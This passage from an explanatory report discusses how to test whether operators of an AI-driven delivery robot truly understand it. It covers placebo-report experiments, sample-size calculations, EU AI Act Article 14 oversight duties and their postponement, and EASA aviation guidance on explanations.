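The evidence that the scale can detect a bad explanation is weaker. Eight volunteers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of subjects such as how cruise control works. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. An operator who reads a fluent, detailed but false account of her robot lacks these clues and may rate it as highly as a true one.

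People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an *illusion of explanatory depth*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write down, step by step, how each one works. When people rated their understanding again, their ratings fell.

The psychologists suggested that people overestimate their understanding partly because they mistake what they can see for what they know. A display full of plans and reasons might make that mistake more likely. The company can check by using the same procedure, asking operators to rate their understanding, write down what the robot does at each kind of barrier, and then rate themselves again. Someone then has to grade the written answers, because the second rating is still the operator's opinion.

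Operators may ignore a display they find confusing, so low satisfaction is useful to detect, and the individual questionnaire items can help identify what needs fixing. But high satisfaction is weak evidence of understanding, because operators may just like the writing or layout, or wrongly believe they understand.

### A comparison that isolates the model

Adding a self-model often changes how the machine behaves. If the model makes the robot slow down near roadworks at dusk, the robot will hit fewer fences even if the operator learns nothing. That may be a good reason to build the model, but a test of understanding has to hold the robot's performance constant. Every group of operators should supervise the same robot, with the same routes, obstacles and faults, and only the information they receive should differ.

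At least one group should receive no reports from the model and another should receive accurate ones. A third group should receive placebo reports, which look the same but carry no information about the current route. The easiest way to make them is to shuffle the real reports between routes, so that each label appears as often as before. Suppose the results are:

| Reports | Failed deliveries per 100 |
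|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Shuffled | 26 |
| Accurate | 18 |

Compared with no reports, accurate reports prevent 12 failures and shuffled reports prevent four, perhaps because any report makes people more careful. Only eight of the 12 therefore depend on the information being right.

Shuffled reports can also do harm, since people tend to follow them. If some operators trusted a false "very good" label, the shuffled group did worse than it would have with a harmless message, and the estimate of eight is too high. Researchers could measure how much too high by adding a fourth group that sees only a neutral message, such as "route check complete". To test a user model, they could give the robot another operator's model, so that it adapts just as often but to the wrong person. Researchers should use placebos like these in a simulator, because on a real road they could cause an accident.

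The test also needs enough cases where the machine is wrong, including some where the self-model wrongly reports good confidence before a failure. If the robot fails once in 200 deliveries, a session of 40 will probably contain no failures. Researchers can raise the rate to ten in 40, but participants will then become more suspicious than they would be at work. Some sessions should therefore keep the normal rate and place a single failure near the end.

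Most of the evidence on displays and explanations comes from short experiments. In a longer study, developers used Zhou and colleagues' user model for three weeks, but the study had no comparison group. Over time, operators may learn the robot's habits, forget the rare ones or stop reading the reports. The company should repeat the test after four to six weeks with new cases, and switch the display off for half of those cases. An operator who predicts well without the display has learned something about the robot, while one who predicts well only with it depends on it and will be in difficulty when it fails.

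### How many people a study needs

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the study has to detect. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, four studies out of five would find it statistically significant. With the usual 5% threshold and a standardised difference $d$, the approximate numbers are:

$$n_{\text{both conditions}} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \qquad n_{\text{per group}} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

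In the shared-kitchen experiment, inference raised agreement with "I understand the agent" by 0.18 standard deviations. A study needs 242 people who each try both conditions, or 484 in each of two separate groups, to detect a difference of that size. Allowing for a few dropouts, that means recruiting about 250 people, or about 500 per group.

The first formula assumes that $d$ is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes. Published values of $d$ often divide by the spread of the scores instead, in which case the required number must be multiplied by $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between a person's two scores. The required number is still 242 at a correlation of 0.5, but falls to 97 at 0.8 and rises to 387 at 0.2.

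Many studies in this field have 20 to 70 participants. The table shows what studies of this size can detect if each participant gives one score per condition.

| Participants | Chance of detecting 0.18, everyone tries both | Smallest difference with 80% power, everyone tries both | Smallest difference with 80% power, two equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 in 8 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 40 | About 1 in 5 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
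| 70 | About 1 in 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A small study that finds no significant difference therefore provides little evidence about whether a modest benefit exists. If 40 people try both versions and their average scores are identical, the 95% interval for the difference still runs from about −0.31 to 0.31.

Small studies that find a significant difference tend to exaggerate it. If the true difference is 0.18, a study of 20 people has to measure a difference of about 0.45, two and a half times as large, for the result to count as significant. Anyone who reads only the significant results will expect too much from the display.

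Repeated measurements make each person's score more reliable. Players in the shared-kitchen experiment rated the agent after each of six games, which helps to explain why a difference of 0.18 was significant with 68 people. But repeated measurements don't add people to the sample, so a study that collects 500 answers from 20 people still has a sample of 20.

Having everyone try both versions requires fewer participants, but it causes problems when the display teaches something. An operator who has learned the kerb limit from the accurate display still knows it when she moves to the version without that display. Reversing the order for half the participants balances this effect but doesn't remove it. A test of lasting understanding needs separate groups, and therefore many more people.

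The company may not need to detect an improvement as small as 0.18 standard deviations. If the self-model is worth its price only if it improves results by at least half a standard deviation, about 32 people are enough when each tries both versions, or 63 per group when each tries only one. The company should choose the smallest improvement that would justify the price before it sees any results.

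### What the EU AI Act asks of an overseer

The law may also require evidence that operators understand. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, a provider must supply such a system so that its overseers can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The article doesn't set a test for any of them, but some tests could be based on the methods above.

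| What the overseer must be able to do | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Predictions on new cases, including failures, and freeze questions |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | How often she accepts wrong output |
| Interpret its output correctly | Whether she can say what "good confidence" means for this route |
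| Decide not to use it, or override it | Takeover choices compared with what would have happened |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | Timed stopping exercises |

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. This requires few resources, but it can record that training took place without showing that anyone learned from it. The auditor could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set time, and measure whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override those outputs correctly.

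The second approach produces much better evidence, but it requires time and people who know how to run such studies. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after updates or changes of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

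The *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard published by DIN, the German standards institute, has a part on human oversight that was open for comment until 7 October 2026.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A system on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

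The same regulation moves machinery to its own sector's rules. If the delivery robot counts as machinery and its AI performs a safety function, the company's oversight requirements would come from those rules. The European Commission has to add requirements to them that reflect those of the AI Act, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Aviation guidance

Aviation has more specific guidance on what to tell the operator. In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set out objectives for explaining machine-learning systems to pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. They apply to systems that at least help someone decide, such as an assistant that proposes where to divert a flight. Simpler aids, such as an improved display of nearby traffic, need only follow the existing rules for interfaces.

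EASA asks for explanations that are clear, relevant, suitably detailed, well timed and valid. An explanation is relevant if the person can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. This criterion concerns reliance, so a satisfaction questionnaire alone couldn't show that a design meets it. EASA illustrates timing with a system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage. The crew should be told before the system does this, because lowering the undercarriage changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency with no time to read, the explanation can come afterwards.

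EASA also suggests that people who trust a system may accept less detail. Designers should be careful with this advice, because people may stop checking the reasons a highly reliable aid gives, as Gegoff's group suspected. An operator who trusts the machine too much may need a specific reason to doubt it more than they need a shorter message.

The concept paper requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid, but unlike for most of the other objectives, it describes no way to show this. An applicant could test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and running the system again, as researchers did with language models. The paper also calls for recordings that allow investigators to reconstruct how the system and the person interacted. An airline could use the same recordings to find moments when a pilot seemed surprised and turn them into new test cases.

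These objectives are guidance rather than law. EASA already has a certification specification for the flight decks of large aeroplanes that covers how design contributes to crew errors, but it found no equivalent requirement for air traffic control equipment. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper for comment in June, extending the guidance to operations where the human is remote or absent.

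For a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) drew up questions to put to applicants. One is whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An applicant could answer with results from simulator sessions in which the automation fails without warning while the pilot or controller is busy with something else.
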